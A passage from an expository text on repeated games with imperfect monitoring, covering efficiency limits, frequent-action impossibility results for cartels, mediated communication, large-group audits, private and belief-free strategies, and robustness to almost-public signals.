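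Songzi Du later found that the published proof of this lemma was wrong. An *Erratum* confirms the lemma and gives a new proof using the dual of the linear program for two players. Suitable transfers fail to exist only if some combination of the two players' deviations is profitable and its effects on the signals cancel out. Pairwise identifiability means that any combination whose effects cancel out splits into separate undetectable deviations by each player. Neither deviation can be profitable, because the profile is enforceable.

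When each player's action produces an independent signal, the conditions are easier to meet. Fudenberg and Levine showed in their 1989 working paper that individual full rank is then enough for transfers without loss. Wolitzky notes that the Nash-threat theorem needs no rank assumption in this case if each player's realised payoff depends only on her own action and the public signal.

Cavounidis and colleagues also extend their folk theorem for Blackwell equilibria to independent signals, assuming individual full rank and a public random draw. Their minmax payoff is sometimes higher than the usual one, because players who randomise while punishing someone must expect the same current payoff from each action they use.

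### Reaching efficiency exactly

By the folk theorem, patient partners can get arbitrarily close to a total payoff of 4, but no PPE reaches it in the partnership with separate signals. An exactly efficient equilibrium needs efficient continuation payoffs after every signal that can occur on the path of play, and here every signal can occur. Since $(2, 2)$ is the only feasible payoff pair with a total of 4, continuation payoffs would be the same after every signal, and both partners would shirk.

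No PPE payoff lies on the rest of the efficient frontier either. Suppose some did lie on the part between $(-1, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$, where partner 1 always works, and consider the one best for partner 1.

- If partner 2 shirks for certain today, partner 1 gets −1 today and can't get more than her current equilibrium payoff later. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore at most −1.
- If partner 2 works with positive probability, he must lose at least 2.5 when his signal is bad rather than good. Along this part of the frontier, partner 1 gains 3 for every 1 that he loses, so she must be at least 7.5 worse off when his signal is good. A good signal about him arrives at least half the time, which costs her at least 3.75 on average. She earns at most 2 today, so her equilibrium payoff is at most −1.75.

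Partner 1 can always secure 0 by shirking, so both cases are impossible. The same argument applies to the other part of the frontier with the partners' roles reversed.

One exception arises when some signals can occur only if somebody deviates. If two working partners never produced a bad signal, with $q = 0.5$ as before, grim trigger would give each a payoff of exactly 2 for any $\delta$ of at least 0.5. The threat of mutual shirking wouldn't lower their payoffs because they would never carry it out. Fudenberg and colleagues (2007) describe a similar case studied by Athey and Bagwell, in which firms report their costs and then set prices. The equilibrium assigns one price to each report, so any other price reveals a deviation, and the firms can punish it with an inefficient one-shot equilibrium.

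Fudenberg and colleagues also give a test for equilibria that stay efficient after every history. They solve the linear programs using only actions whose payoffs lie on a flat part of the efficient frontier and continuation payoffs on that same part. If the resulting set of payoffs is nonempty, sufficiently patient players can attain every payoff vector in its relative interior exactly.

van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2015), in *Efficient outcomes in repeated games with limited monitoring*, identify a class of games that pass this test with only two signals. In these games, the players get in each other's way, so that efficiency requires them to take turns. One example is a partnership in which a good signal is most likely when exactly one partner works. Suppose its probability is 0.9 in that case, 0.5 if both work and 0.2 if neither does. A partner who works alone gets 0 while the other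 gets 3. If both shirk, each gets 1, and if both work, each gets about −1.14.

Since only one partner should work at a time, the signal is evidence only about that partner's effort. Suppose each partner expects a payoff of 1.5 and $\delta = 0.9$. If partner 1 works today, her continuation payoff is 1.683 after a good signal and 1.524 after a bad one, and the two partners' continuation payoffs sum to 3. Shirking would earn her 1 more today but lower the chance of a good signal by 0.7, so she is indifferent between working and shirking. Partner 1 has the higher continuation payoff after either signal, so partner 2 works next.

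The partners can keep this up only if each always expects a payoff of at least $0.9/0.7$, or 1.286. A partner who works must get more after a good signal than after a bad one, and if she shirked, she would still receive a good signal one time in five. For $\delta \ge 0.885$, every division of the total of 3 that gives each partner at least 1.286 is a PPE payoff. Greater patience adds no efficient payoffs. If mutual shirking gave each partner 1.17 or more instead of 1, no efficient PPE would exist at any discount factor, because the two minimum payoffs would add up to at least 3.

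van der Schaar and colleagues apply the same approach to a contest in which rivals' efforts reduce the chance that anyone wins the prize. It is most efficient for one player to compete at a time. If the organiser announces only whether someone won, the players must respond to every kind of deviation in the same way. If the organiser also names the winner, they can single out a player who competed out of turn, which may allow a wider range of equilibria.

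## More frequent signals and larger groups

The folk theorem lets $\delta$ approach 1 while each signal stays as informative as before. This describes partners whose interest rate falls. Partners who switch from yearly to daily decisions also have a higher $\delta$, but each of their signals then covers only a day's work. If the interest rate is $r$ per year and a period lasts $\Delta$ years, then $\delta = e^{-r\Delta}$. At 10 per cent a year, $\delta$ is 0.905 with yearly periods and 0.9997 with daily ones, although the partners discount a payoff a year away by the same amount in both cases.

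Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguish the effects of three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before players see the accumulated signals. All three have the same effect when players observe one another's actions. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less cooperation possible when the interest rate is low.

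### Bad news and good news

Suppose that the partnership's payoffs are now rates per year and that customer complaints arrive at random moments. They arrive at rate $\beta$ if both partners work and at a higher rate $\mu$ otherwise. In a short period, the chance of a complaint is about $\beta\Delta$ or $\mu\Delta$, and the chance of two is negligible. The probability of a good signal (no complaint) is therefore $p \approx 1-\beta\Delta$ if both work and $q \approx 1-\mu\Delta$ if one shirks. Grim trigger's condition, $\delta(3p-2q) \ge 1$, becomes

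$$(1-r\Delta)\,\bigl(1+(2\mu-3\beta)\Delta\bigr) \ge 1,$$

which holds for very short periods if $r < 2\mu - 3\beta$. The best symmetric payoff, $2-(1-p)/(p-q)$, tends to $2-\beta/(\mu-\beta)$.

When complaints arrive on average once a year if both partners work and five times a year otherwise, the partners can sustain effort at any interest rate below 700 per cent a year, and their best symmetric payoff tends to 1.75 as periods shorten. Shorter periods make false alarms rarer in each period, but they reduce the extra risk of a complaint from shirking in the same proportion. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the partners give up after about one complaint in 70, so cooperation lasts 70 years on average.

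Now suppose that the news is good. Breakthroughs arrive five times a year if both partners work and once a year otherwise. Partners who already expect their best equilibrium payoff can't be rewarded with a higher one after a breakthrough, so they must be punished when none occurs. The chance of a day without a breakthrough is 98.6 per cent if both work and 99.7 per cent if one shirks. To deter shirking, such a day would have to lower each partner's payoff by 92 times the gain from a day's shirking. Partners who both work would suffer this loss almost every day, while a day of mutual effort is worth only twice the gain from shirking.

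For a period of any length, the expected loss is at least $1/(e^{4\Delta}-1)$. This exceeds 2 when periods are shorter than about 37 days, and then no symmetric equilibrium gives the partners more than 0, however low the interest rate. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, remark that asymmetric equilibria may preserve some cooperation when news is good, but no pure-strategy PPE can do so in this partnership. A partner who works alone doesn't change the rate of breakthroughs, so no promise of future payoffs can motivate her. When both work, both must lose future payoffs after the same days without a breakthrough.

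The next table gives the best symmetric payoff at an interest rate of 10 per cent. In the last column, the partners see a measure of average output with normally distributed noise. Over a year, one partner's shirking lowers this measure by two standard deviations.

| Length of period | Complaints | Breakthroughs | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Month | 1.99 | 0 | 1.80 |
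| Week | 1.96 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Day | 1.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |

When the signals are complaints, longer periods help because the partners can count the complaints before reacting. If they decide monthly, they can ignore one or two complaints and react only to three or more, which are much stronger evidence of shirking. In a very short period, they almost never see more than one.

Delaying reports has a similar benefit. Suppose the partners can change their effort at any time but see the year's complaints only at its end, and sometimes give up if there were four or more. Honest partners face that many in only 1.9 per cent of years. If the partners are very patient, each gets about 1.92, compared with 1.75 when they see every complaint at once.

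### Why normal noise defeats a cartel

Sannikov and Skrzypacz study two firms that sell the same product and, like the trigger-price cartel, see only a noisy market price. The average price over a period of length $\Delta$ is normally distributed, with a mean that depends on total output and variance $\sigma^2/\Delta$. As periods shrink, the firms' highest total profit in any pure-strategy PPE falls to the Cournot level.

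The proof compares how fast the costs and benefits of collusion shrink.

1. A firm that overproduces for one period gains an amount proportional to $\Delta$. The future profit it can lose is bounded, so overproducing must raise the probability of a price war by an amount roughly proportional to $\Delta$.
2. Overproducing lowers the mean price by a fixed amount, while the standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma/\sqrt{\Delta}$. Measured in standard deviations, the price therefore shifts by an amount proportional to only $\sqrt{\Delta}$.
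3. The extra chance of a price below the trigger is about this shift times the height of the bell curve at the trigger. For the product to be proportional to $\Delta$, the height must be proportional to $\sqrt\Delta$. The chance that honest firms start a war then shrinks only about as fast as $\sqrt{\Delta}$.

If periods become a hundred times shorter, the profit from colluding in each period falls to a hundredth, but the expected cost of price wars falls only to roughly a tenth. As periods get shorter still, price wars eventually cost firms more than they gain from colluding.

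Firms that can react every day cannot simply behave as if they reacted once a month. After two weeks of high prices, a firm knows that a price war at the end of the month is unlikely, so it overproduces. After two weeks of low prices, it would cut back to avoid the war, but it expects its rival to cut back too. Both firms foresee this and overproduce from the start.

Asymmetric arrangements fail too. Suppose the firms take turns as monopolist while the other produces nothing. To stop the idle firm from selling secretly, they could extend the monopolist's turn whenever the price is low. But the monopolist would then overproduce to lower the price and prolong its turn. More generally, a little extra output has the same effect on the price whichever firm produces it. Adding the two firms' incentive constraints therefore cancels any transfer between them, including payments of money, and leaves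 the constraint a symmetric cartel would face.

In one of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's examples, perfect collusion would raise profits 12.5 per cent above the Cournot level. With an interest rate of 10 per cent and a hundred output decisions a year, the firms can raise profits by at most 1.5 per cent. They do best at an intermediate frequency, because deviating is too profitable when decisions are very rare.

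The order of the limits matters. If the period length is fixed and the interest rate falls towards zero, the firms can come arbitrarily close to perfect collusion, because they need to react only to extremely low prices.

The result also depends on the market. If an outside agency publishes a survey of output at fixed intervals, the firms can ignore the daily price and use the survey to collude. Capacity limits can also help. A monopolist already producing at full capacity can't flood the market, so two firms that can pay each other may successfully take turns as monopolist. With capacity limits, some randomised profiles might also let the firms tell their deviations apart, so the result may not extend to every mixed PPE.

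Sannikov and Skrzypacz think the lysine cartel, whose members sold an amino acid used in animal feed, ran into this problem. The cartel first set a target price, but when prices fell, its members couldn't tell who was responsible. They then had a trade association collect each firm's sales every month, and a firm that had sold too much would have to buy from those that had sold too little. Because the reports were monthly and covered individual firms, two of the conditions for the impossibility result no longer held.

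Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) extend the analysis to two-player games in general in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions*. When players act frequently, sudden events such as complaints can support both transfers between players and punishments that hurt everyone, while continuous noisy information can support only transfers.

### Rahman's reply

Rahman (2014), in *The Power of Communication*, shows that firms in the same kind of market can collude if they communicate, for example through a trade association. He proposes two ways for them to do so, secret monitoring and infrequent coordination. His equilibria are not PPE of the original game, because a mediator sends the players private recommendations and future play can depend on them.

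Rahman (2014), in *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree*, works out both for a prisoner's dilemma with normal noise. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. In one version of the game, the public signal drifts upwards at rate 8 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 1 if neither does. When periods are very short, the players' total payoff is at most 1 in any public equilibrium without communication, the same total as when only one cooperates.

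With secret monitoring, the mediator usually tells each player to cooperate but occasionally, say one time in twenty, tells a player to defect. After the signal appears, the mediator announces what he recommended. If he told only one player to defect, that player transfers future payoffs to the cooperator if the signal rose and receives them from the cooperator if it fell. If he gave both players the same recommendation, there is no transfer.

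A player who has been told to cooperate doesn't know whether she is being tested, so she has a reason to cooperate every time. The player told to defect has no reason to disobey, because he benefits if the signal falls and defecting makes that more likely. Whatever one player loses, the other gains. The players get 0.95 each, or 1.9 in total, and if they are patient enough, they can bring the total close to 2 by testing less often.

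This scheme requires that cooperation always push the signal in the same direction. If it doesn't, the players can coordinate infrequently. The mediator keeps a secret score for each player over a block of time, perhaps a week, and punishes a player whose score is bad enough at the end of the block. A rise in the public signal counts for or against her depending on what the mediator secretly told the other player to do. Her score tends to get worse if she disobeys. While she obeys, it is equally likely to move either way, whatever signals she sees, so she never learns that she is safe from punishment.

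Longer blocks make false alarms much rarer. Suppose an honest player's score has to be three standard deviations from its average before she is punished. If players are very patient, punishments then reduce each player's expected payoff by about 0.20, where full cooperation is worth 1. With blocks eleven times as long, the threshold is ten standard deviations away and the loss falls to about 0.02. Together, the two methods sustain nearly full cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma as long as the players' actions have any effect on the signal.

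In Rahman's online appendix to *The Power of Communication*, infrequent coordination works for cartels only under some demand curves, and not under the linear demand that Sannikov and Skrzypacz use in their numerical example. The scheme also cannot deter arbitrarily small increases in output, so the appendix assumes that deviations have some minimum size, as they would if firms could produce only whole units.

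Laboratory evidence partly supports the value of communication. In *Cooperative Institutions*, Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) ran a prisoner's dilemma with frequent actions and noisy signals. Communication always raised payoffs, and in one treatment average payoffs exceeded the maximum possible in any public equilibrium. But subjects earned more when they saw information without delay, whereas the theory suggests that delay should help.

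### A general limit on incentives

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a bound that covers every Nash equilibrium, with public or private signals. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, states it in the form

$$\text{gain from deviating} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times \text{detectability} \times \text{payoff variance}}\,.$$

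The variance is that of a player's per-period payoffs over the course of play. The detectability of a deviation is the sum, over all signals, of the square of the change in the signal's probability, divided by its original probability. For shirking in the original partnership, this is $0.4^2/0.9 + 0.4^2/0.1$, or about 1.78.

A deviation changes a player's expected continuation payoff by the covariance between the continuation payoff and the relative changes in the signals' probabilities. The bound uses the fact that this covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. So a deviation that barely affects the signals' probabilities is hard to deter unless continuation payoffs vary a lot, and they can vary only if the player's payoffs in later periods do.

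If detectability is very small compared with $1-\delta$, cooperation is impossible. Shorter periods are a borderline case, because both quantities shrink in proportion to $\Delta$. In the partnership, detectability is about $16\Delta$ with complaints, $4\Delta$ with normal noise and $3.2\Delta$ with breakthroughs, while $1-\delta$ is about $0.1\Delta$. The bound therefore does not rule out cooperation in any of the three cases, even though symmetric PPE achieve it only with complaints.

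### Large groups

In a large group, each member has little influence on a shared signal. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) lets the number of players $N$, the discount factor and the amount of information $K$ in the public signal vary together. It assumes that every player sometimes takes an unintended action. $K$ can be the logarithm of the number of possible signals or a measure of how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the actions.

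If $(1-\delta)N/K$ becomes very large, then however the group designs its signals, PPE payoffs can't be much better than those from play in which the average member would gain almost nothing by deviating in the current period. If instead $(1-\delta)N\log(N)/K$ approaches 0, a folk theorem holds, and random audits are enough to support it. After each period, the group publicly selects members at random, in a number proportional to $K$, and reveals what they did. Patience therefore has to grow only slightly faster than $N/K$, the number of members per unit of information.

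A group total contains little information. If 1,000 members each decide whether to contribute, the number of contributors has 1,001 possible values, so observing it conveys at most about 10 bits, which is no more than ten yes-or-no audits could convey.

The proof of the negative result uses the same geometry as the disc of payoffs for two patient partners. The players' average influence on the signal is at most of order $\sqrt{K/N}$. Continuation payoffs can move sideways without wasting value by at most order $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$, in units of current payoffs. The product of these two bounds limits the average incentive, which therefore vanishes when $(1-\delta)N/K$ grows without limit.

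Groups that punish everyone together need far more patience. Suppose members who intend to contribute fail one time in ten, and those who intend to shirk contribute by accident equally often. A member who intends to shirk gains 1 per period. The group sees only the total and punishes everyone if it is too low, but it wants false alarms to lower each member's payoff by no more than 0.3 per period on average. The threshold then has to be low, at about half the membership, and one member's decision almost never determines whether the total crosses it. The table compares the penalty this requires with the penalty needed if the group instead audits one random member each period and punishes only that member, if caught not contributing.

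| Members | Group punished if contributions are at most | Penalty for each member, group punishment | Penalty for one member, random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 168 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 39,000 | 25 |
| 50 | 26 | 33 billion | 62.5 |

The largest possible penalty is proportional to $1/(1-\delta)$, so a group of 50 that punishes collectively would need a discount factor within roughly one ten-billionth of 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in strongly symmetric equilibria, $1/(1-\delta)$ must in general grow almost exponentially with the size of the group. They conclude that a large group trying to fund a public good should audit a few members' contributions instead of monitoring the total. They don't show that audits are optimal, and a more sophisticated way of monitoring several members jointly might do slightly better.

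In *Repeated games with many players*, the published version of this work, Sugaya and Wolitzky express the limit in terms of channel capacity, the most information the signals can carry about the players' actions. Cooperation is impossible if the capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate.

Collective punishment is so inefficient because signals are noisy. Wolitzky describes a large population whose members meet in random pairs, play a prisoner's dilemma and see exactly what their current partner does, but nothing else. If everyone cooperates until they meet a defector and then defects forever, a single defection spreads through the population almost exponentially. Cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium if $(1-\delta)\log N$ is small enough, a far weaker requirement than with noisy totals. The threat isn't always credible, however, because a patient player who meets a defector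 early may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread.

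## Strategies that also use a player's own past actions

When players use pure strategies and every signal is always possible, restricting them to public strategies excludes no equilibrium outcomes. A player who randomises, however, is the only one who knows which action she took. This knowledge can help her interpret the signal, but a public strategy requires her to ignore her own past actions.

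Mailath and Morris point out that the restriction matters only for players who randomise during the game. Suppose a partner tosses one coin before the game, then follows grim trigger after heads and always shirks after tails. Both strategies are public, but described period by period, her action in period 2 depends on whether she worked in period 1, because that shows how the coin fell.

### Punishing only after one's own shirking

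In an earlier example with the partnership's payoff table, a good signal has probability 0.9 if both partners work, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Shirking by partner 2 raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.2 if partner 1 works, and from 0.2 to 0.9 if partner 1 shirks. A bad signal is therefore much stronger evidence that partner 2 shirked when partner 1 has also shirked, and only partner 1 knows when she has done so.

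When a bad signal is stronger evidence of shirking, partners who work lose less from the punishments that deter it. Suppose a bad signal has probability $b$ if a partner works and $Lb$ if the partner shirks. A penalty $z$ after a bad signal offsets the gain of 1 from shirking when $(L-1)bz = 1$. A partner who works then loses an average of $bz = 1/(L-1)$ per period, which is 1 when $L = 2$ and 0.286 when $L = 4.5$.

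Kandori and Obara use this kind of information in a strategy with two states. Each player keeps track of her own state, which the other can't see. At $\delta = 0.9$, the following strategy of this type is an equilibrium of the example:

- **Cooperative state.** The partner works with probability 0.863 and shirks with probability 0.137. She moves to the punishment state only if she shirked and the signal was bad.
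- **Punishment state.** She shirks. After a good signal, she returns to the cooperative state with probability 0.137.

Both partners start in the cooperative state. Partner 2's payoff then depends only on partner 1's state:

| Partner 1's state | Partner 2 works | Partner 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.1 × 1.590 + 0.9 × 1.273 = 1.304 | 0.1 × 2.590 + 0.9 × 1.161 = 1.304 |
| Punishment | 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.270 = 0.143 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.159 = 0.143 |

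Working and shirking are equally good for partner 2 whichever state partner 1 is in, so he doesn't need to know or even guess that state. Every strategy he could use, including the two-state strategy, gives him 1.304 from the start. The same is true for partner 1. Game theorists call such equilibria belief-free.

No PPE of this game gives the partners more than 2.085 in total, or 1.042 each, at any discount factor. A public strategy can also have the partners shirk occasionally, but they must respond to a bad signal the same way whether they worked or shirked. Because they usually work, most punishments are based on the weaker evidence, a bad signal after working.

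More patient partners can test each other less often, because the same punishment state is a larger loss in units of current payoff. At $\delta = 0.99$, they shirk in fewer than one in a hundred periods in the cooperative state and get 1.686 each. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the payoff approaches $2 - 0.286 = 1.714$. This construction doesn't work when $\delta$ is below about 0.874, because the partners would have to shirk so often that the cooperative state would no longer be valuable enough.

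Kandori (1999), in *Check Your Partners' Behavior by Randomization*, compares this use of randomisation to random auditing and shows that it can achieve efficiency in a version of Radner and colleagues' partnership. Rahman's mediator tests colluding firms similarly, by secretly telling one of them to deviate. Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, finds a sequence of two-signal partnerships in which the payoffs from private strategies approach efficiency while the whole set of PPE payoffs shrinks towards the one-shot equilibrium payoff.

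Kandori and Obara also find gains from private strategies in games with enough signals for the folk theorem to hold. Very patient players can already come close to efficiency in these games with public strategies, so private strategies matter mainly for less patient players.

### Why the device fails in the running partnership

In the running partnership, shown in the second row, the evidence is stronger when the partner who interprets it has worked:

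| Chance of a good signal if both, one or neither work | Increase in bad signals if she worked | Increase if she shirked | Cost of punishing after work | Cost of punishing after shirking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 2 times | 4.5 times | 1 | 0.286 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 5 times | 1.6 times | 0.25 | 1.667 |

If the partners punished only after their own shirking, the cooperative state could be worth at most $2 - 1.667 = 0.333$. The punishment state would be worth 0.667, because keeping the other partner indifferent there requires a reward of $1/0.3$, in units of current payoff, after a good signal, and even a partner who shirks gets a good signal one time in five. The punishment state would therefore be worth more than the cooperative state, so the construction fails at every discount factor.

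Punishing after their own effort costs the partners only 0.25, which leads back to 1.75. Occasional shirking would only lower that payoff. In general, this device is worth considering if

$$\frac{1-r}{1-q} > \frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

so that a bad signal is more revealing after a partner's own shirking than after her own effort. The partnership's upper bound of 3.5 on total payoffs applies only to PPE, so the failure of this device doesn't rule out a gain from some other private strategy.

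### Gains in games played only twice

Private strategies can help even when a game is played only twice. Mailath and colleagues give three examples, each with a public signal between the two rounds and no discounting.

In one, two players each choose among three actions:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **r2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **r3** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

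The only one-shot equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities, which gives each an expected payoff of 1. In a PPE they do this in both periods, so each expects 2 in total. They would do better if they could avoid the diagonal of the payoff matrix, where both get 0.

The signal lets them do this in the second period, because it rules out one of three groups of outcomes, one of which is the diagonal. Suppose both randomise in period 1 and the signal rules out the diagonal. Each then repeats her action. A player who chose r1 knows that her opponent chose s2 or s3, with equal probability, and will repeat that choice. Repeating r1 gives her 1.5 on average, while r2 would give her 0.5 and r3 would give her 1. After the other two signals, the players shift their actions to avoid the diagonal again. Each gets 2.5 over the two periods.

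The players' second-period actions form a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player receives private advice, which may be related to the advice others receive, and nobody gains by ignoring it. Here, each player's own first-period action and the signal together serve as the advice.

Another example uses a private coin to punish a player without the punisher's knowledge:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
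|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 6, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **r2** | 5, 6 | 1, 5 | 11, 0 | 11, 1 |
| **r3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

In the only one-shot equilibrium, both players mix equally over their first two actions, and each gets a payoff of 3. The players would like to play r3 against s3 or s4, but then player 1 could gain 1 by switching to r2.

In period 1, player 1 chooses r3 and player 2 tosses a coin to choose between s3 and s4. There are two signals, which are equally likely unless player 1 deviates to r2. If he does, he learns from the signal how player 2's coin landed. In period 2, player 2 plays s2 if her coin and the signal match in a certain way, and s1 otherwise. If player 1 kept to r3, the match is a matter of chance, so from his point of view she plays s1 and s2 with equal probability, as in the one-shot equilibrium. If he deviated, the coin and signal always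 match, so she always plays s2.

He can then get at most 1 in period 2, instead of 3. He would lose 2 to gain 1, so he doesn't deviate. Player 2 never learns whether she is punishing him. She believes that he is mixing equally between r1 and r2, which makes her indifferent between s1 and s2. Each player gets 13 over the two periods, compared with 6 in the only PPE.

This equilibrium still exists after a small change to the payoffs alone or to the signal probabilities alone, but after almost any small change to both, the PPE is the only sequential equilibrium.

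The third example is the three-player game discussed earlier, in which two players mistakenly blame each other for a deviation. Unlike the pure equilibrium, a mixed version remains an equilibrium when the signal has small errors. Players 1 and 2 each choose c with probability 0.9 in period 1. If player 3 deviates, the harsh punishment follows with probability 0.81, which still deters him.

These gains would be impossible if the players could see each other's actions, so less information can lead to better equilibria. By contrast, Kandori showed that more precise signals never shrink the set of PPE payoffs when public randomisation is available.

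### Lower minmax payoffs

With three or more players, private strategies can also make punishments harsher. In a PPE, players who randomise do so independently, given the public history. But if two players share information that a third lacks, they can coordinate against him in a way he can't predict.

For example, players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails, and player 3 bets that both will choose heads, that both will choose tails, or that they will differ. He gets 1 if he is right. If players 1 and 2 choose independently, they do best by each choosing heads with probability 2/3, which holds his expected payoff to 4/9. With a suitable shared secret, they can make all three outcomes equally likely and hold it to 1/3.

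A public signal can create this secret. Suppose it shows only whether players 1 and 2 chose the same side. Each of them can combine the signal with her own action to work out what the other chose, but player 3 can't, provided he doesn't learn his winnings straight away. Players 1 and 2 can therefore use player 1's last choice as a secret coin flip. If it was heads, each chooses heads next time with probability 0.789, and if it was tails, with probability 0.211. Each of player 3's bets then wins one time in three.

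Mailath and colleagues note that some repeated games therefore have sequential equilibria with payoffs below the standard minmax. This can't happen with two players, since a lone opponent has nobody to coordinate with.

### The case for public strategies

Despite these gains, most of the theory uses public strategies, because they make equilibria far easier to find and check. With private strategies, the method based on sets of continuation payoffs no longer works. In the last period of the twice-played games, equilibrium guarantees only that play after each signal on the equilibrium path is a correlated equilibrium. After player 1 deviates to r2, play isn't even a correlated equilibrium. Checking a profile of private strategies therefore requires working out what each player believes about the others' private histories. The two-state equilibrium avoids this work by making every player indifferent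 between working and shirking at all times, but that indifference creates a different weakness.

Suppose each partner's taste for work varies slightly from period to period, and only she knows it. If working and shirking otherwise give her the same payoff, she will follow her taste. She can still shirk 13.7 per cent of the time by shirking in the periods when she dislikes work most. But she has no reason to shirk more often in the punishment state, since her state affects neither her taste nor her payoff from either action. She would then behave the same way in both states, so the punishment state would not deter the other partner from shirking.

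*(Ab)using Indifference* makes this argument for repeated games in general. With private tastes of this kind, belief-free equilibria can only repeat one-shot equilibria. Other equilibria may still come close to the same behaviour, but they require players to care about each other's private information.

Some PPE are vulnerable too. If the seller tosses a coin in every period, a buyer with a slight private preference would choose the product he likes better, whatever the last signal was.

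*(Ab)using Indifference* also presents PPE as not fully satisfactory. In one of its examples, players contribute to a public good and see only the exact total. Suppose there are three players and each unit contributed is worth 0.75 to every player. After a shortfall, a public strategy makes everyone cut back next period, including the player who caused it. If the punishment lasts one period and exactly offsets the gain from deviating, contributions close to the maximum require a discount factor above 0.5. If players respond only to shortfalls caused by others, the player who caused the shortfall contributes in full while the others cut back, and a discount factor of 1/3 is enough.

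### When the signal is almost public

Public strategies also depend on everyone seeing exactly the same signals. If the two partners' readings of the signal occasionally differ, there is no longer a public history. As described earlier, the profile that follows the last signal can survive small discrepancies, while grim trigger can't.

Mailath and Morris found that the crucial difference is bounded recall, which means that the last $L$ signals, for some fixed number $L$, are enough to determine what everyone does next. They consider pure PPE that are strict, meaning that every player would lose by deviating, in games where every public signal is always possible. If such a PPE has bounded recall, it remains an equilibrium when the private readings are close enough to a public signal. Their notion of closeness has two parts:

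1. Whatever actions the players take, the probability that they all read a given signal is close to its original probability.
2. A player who reads a given signal is almost certain that the others have read the same one.

Mailath and Morris proved this in their 2002 paper for private readings drawn from the same set as the public signals, and extended it in their 2006 paper to more detailed private information. As they explain, a strict equilibrium survives if each player is always nearly certain that the others are in the same state as she is. With bounded recall, old disagreements stop affecting the players' current states, so doubts about the others' states can't build up.

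The 2006 paper also gives a partial converse. A strict PPE with finitely many states, in which early signals can affect behaviour indefinitely, never remains an equilibrium if the private signals are rich enough, however close they are to being public. Some sequence of private signals will leave a player in one state while convincing her that the others are in another.

Even a punishment of fixed length can lack bounded recall. Suppose the partners shirk for two periods after a bad signal and then work again. During a long run of bad signals, each partner repeats this three-period cycle, so if one enters the punishment a period late, they stay one period apart. Someone who sees only the last ten signals, all bad, can't tell where in the cycle a partner is.

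These results are about particular strategy profiles and don't determine which payoffs are possible. Mailath and Morris cite work in which players approximate trigger strategies under private monitoring by randomising. They also cite Cole and Kocherlakota's finding that, in some prisoner's dilemmas, requiring bounded recall drastically shrinks the set of strongly symmetric PPE payoffs.

*Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya and Takahashi, 2010) shows that even bounded recall is not enough without the second part of the closeness requirement. In its construction, the signal comes from a hidden number, which each player sees with a tiny error. A player reads the signal as good if the number she sees is at least 0. The players almost always agree, but a player who sees a number very close to 0 thinks the other is about equally likely to have read the signal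 as good or bad.

We can apply this to the profile that follows the last signal in the running partnership at $\delta = 0.7$. A partner who has just read a barely good signal is supposed to work:

| Her action | Other works | Other shirks | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1.725 | 0.496 | 1.111 |
| Shirk | 1.696 | 0.549 | 1.123 |

When the discount factor is below 0.714, a partner whose signal is just above the cutoff for a good signal prefers to shirk. Raising the cutoff doesn't help, because a partner just above the new one would have the same doubt and also prefer to shirk. When the discount factor is above 0.714, a partner just below the cutoff prefers to work. The two risks balance only when the discount factor is exactly 0.714.

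Sugaya and Takahashi prove that no PPE is robust to all such disturbances if there are two players and two signals, both signals are always possible, and the two risks don't balance exactly. The last condition holds for almost all payoffs, signal probabilities and discount factors if the PPE is strict and does more than repeat one-shot equilibria. Their result doesn't rule out cooperation in the disturbed games, but the players might need a different strategy for each kind of disturbance.

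Belief-free PPE are an exception. Suppose the partners see each other's actions, and each works with probability 0.95 if the other worked last time and 0.58 if not. At $\delta = 0.9$, working lowers a partner's payoff today by 1 and raises the chance that the other works tomorrow by 0.37. The other's effort adds 3 to her payoff, so the discounted expected gain is also 1. This is true whatever the other partner is about to do, so her uncertainty about what he has seen doesn't matter. Sugaya and Takahashi show that, in two-player games, such equilibria are robust if the players are patient enough, their payoffs aren't at the edge of what belief-free equilibria can provide, and the signals satisfy individual full rank even when players randomise. If the noise changes how often a player reads each signal, small adjustments to play in the distant future restore the exact indifference.

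The two-state private equilibrium has the same advantage. It remains an exact equilibrium even when the partners' readings are independent, provided each partner's reading is good with the original probabilities, because each partner's payoff depends only on how the other partner responds to the readings that other partner sees. But small private variations in taste would still undermine the equilibrium.

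## Computing all equilibrium payoffs and working with estimated probabilities

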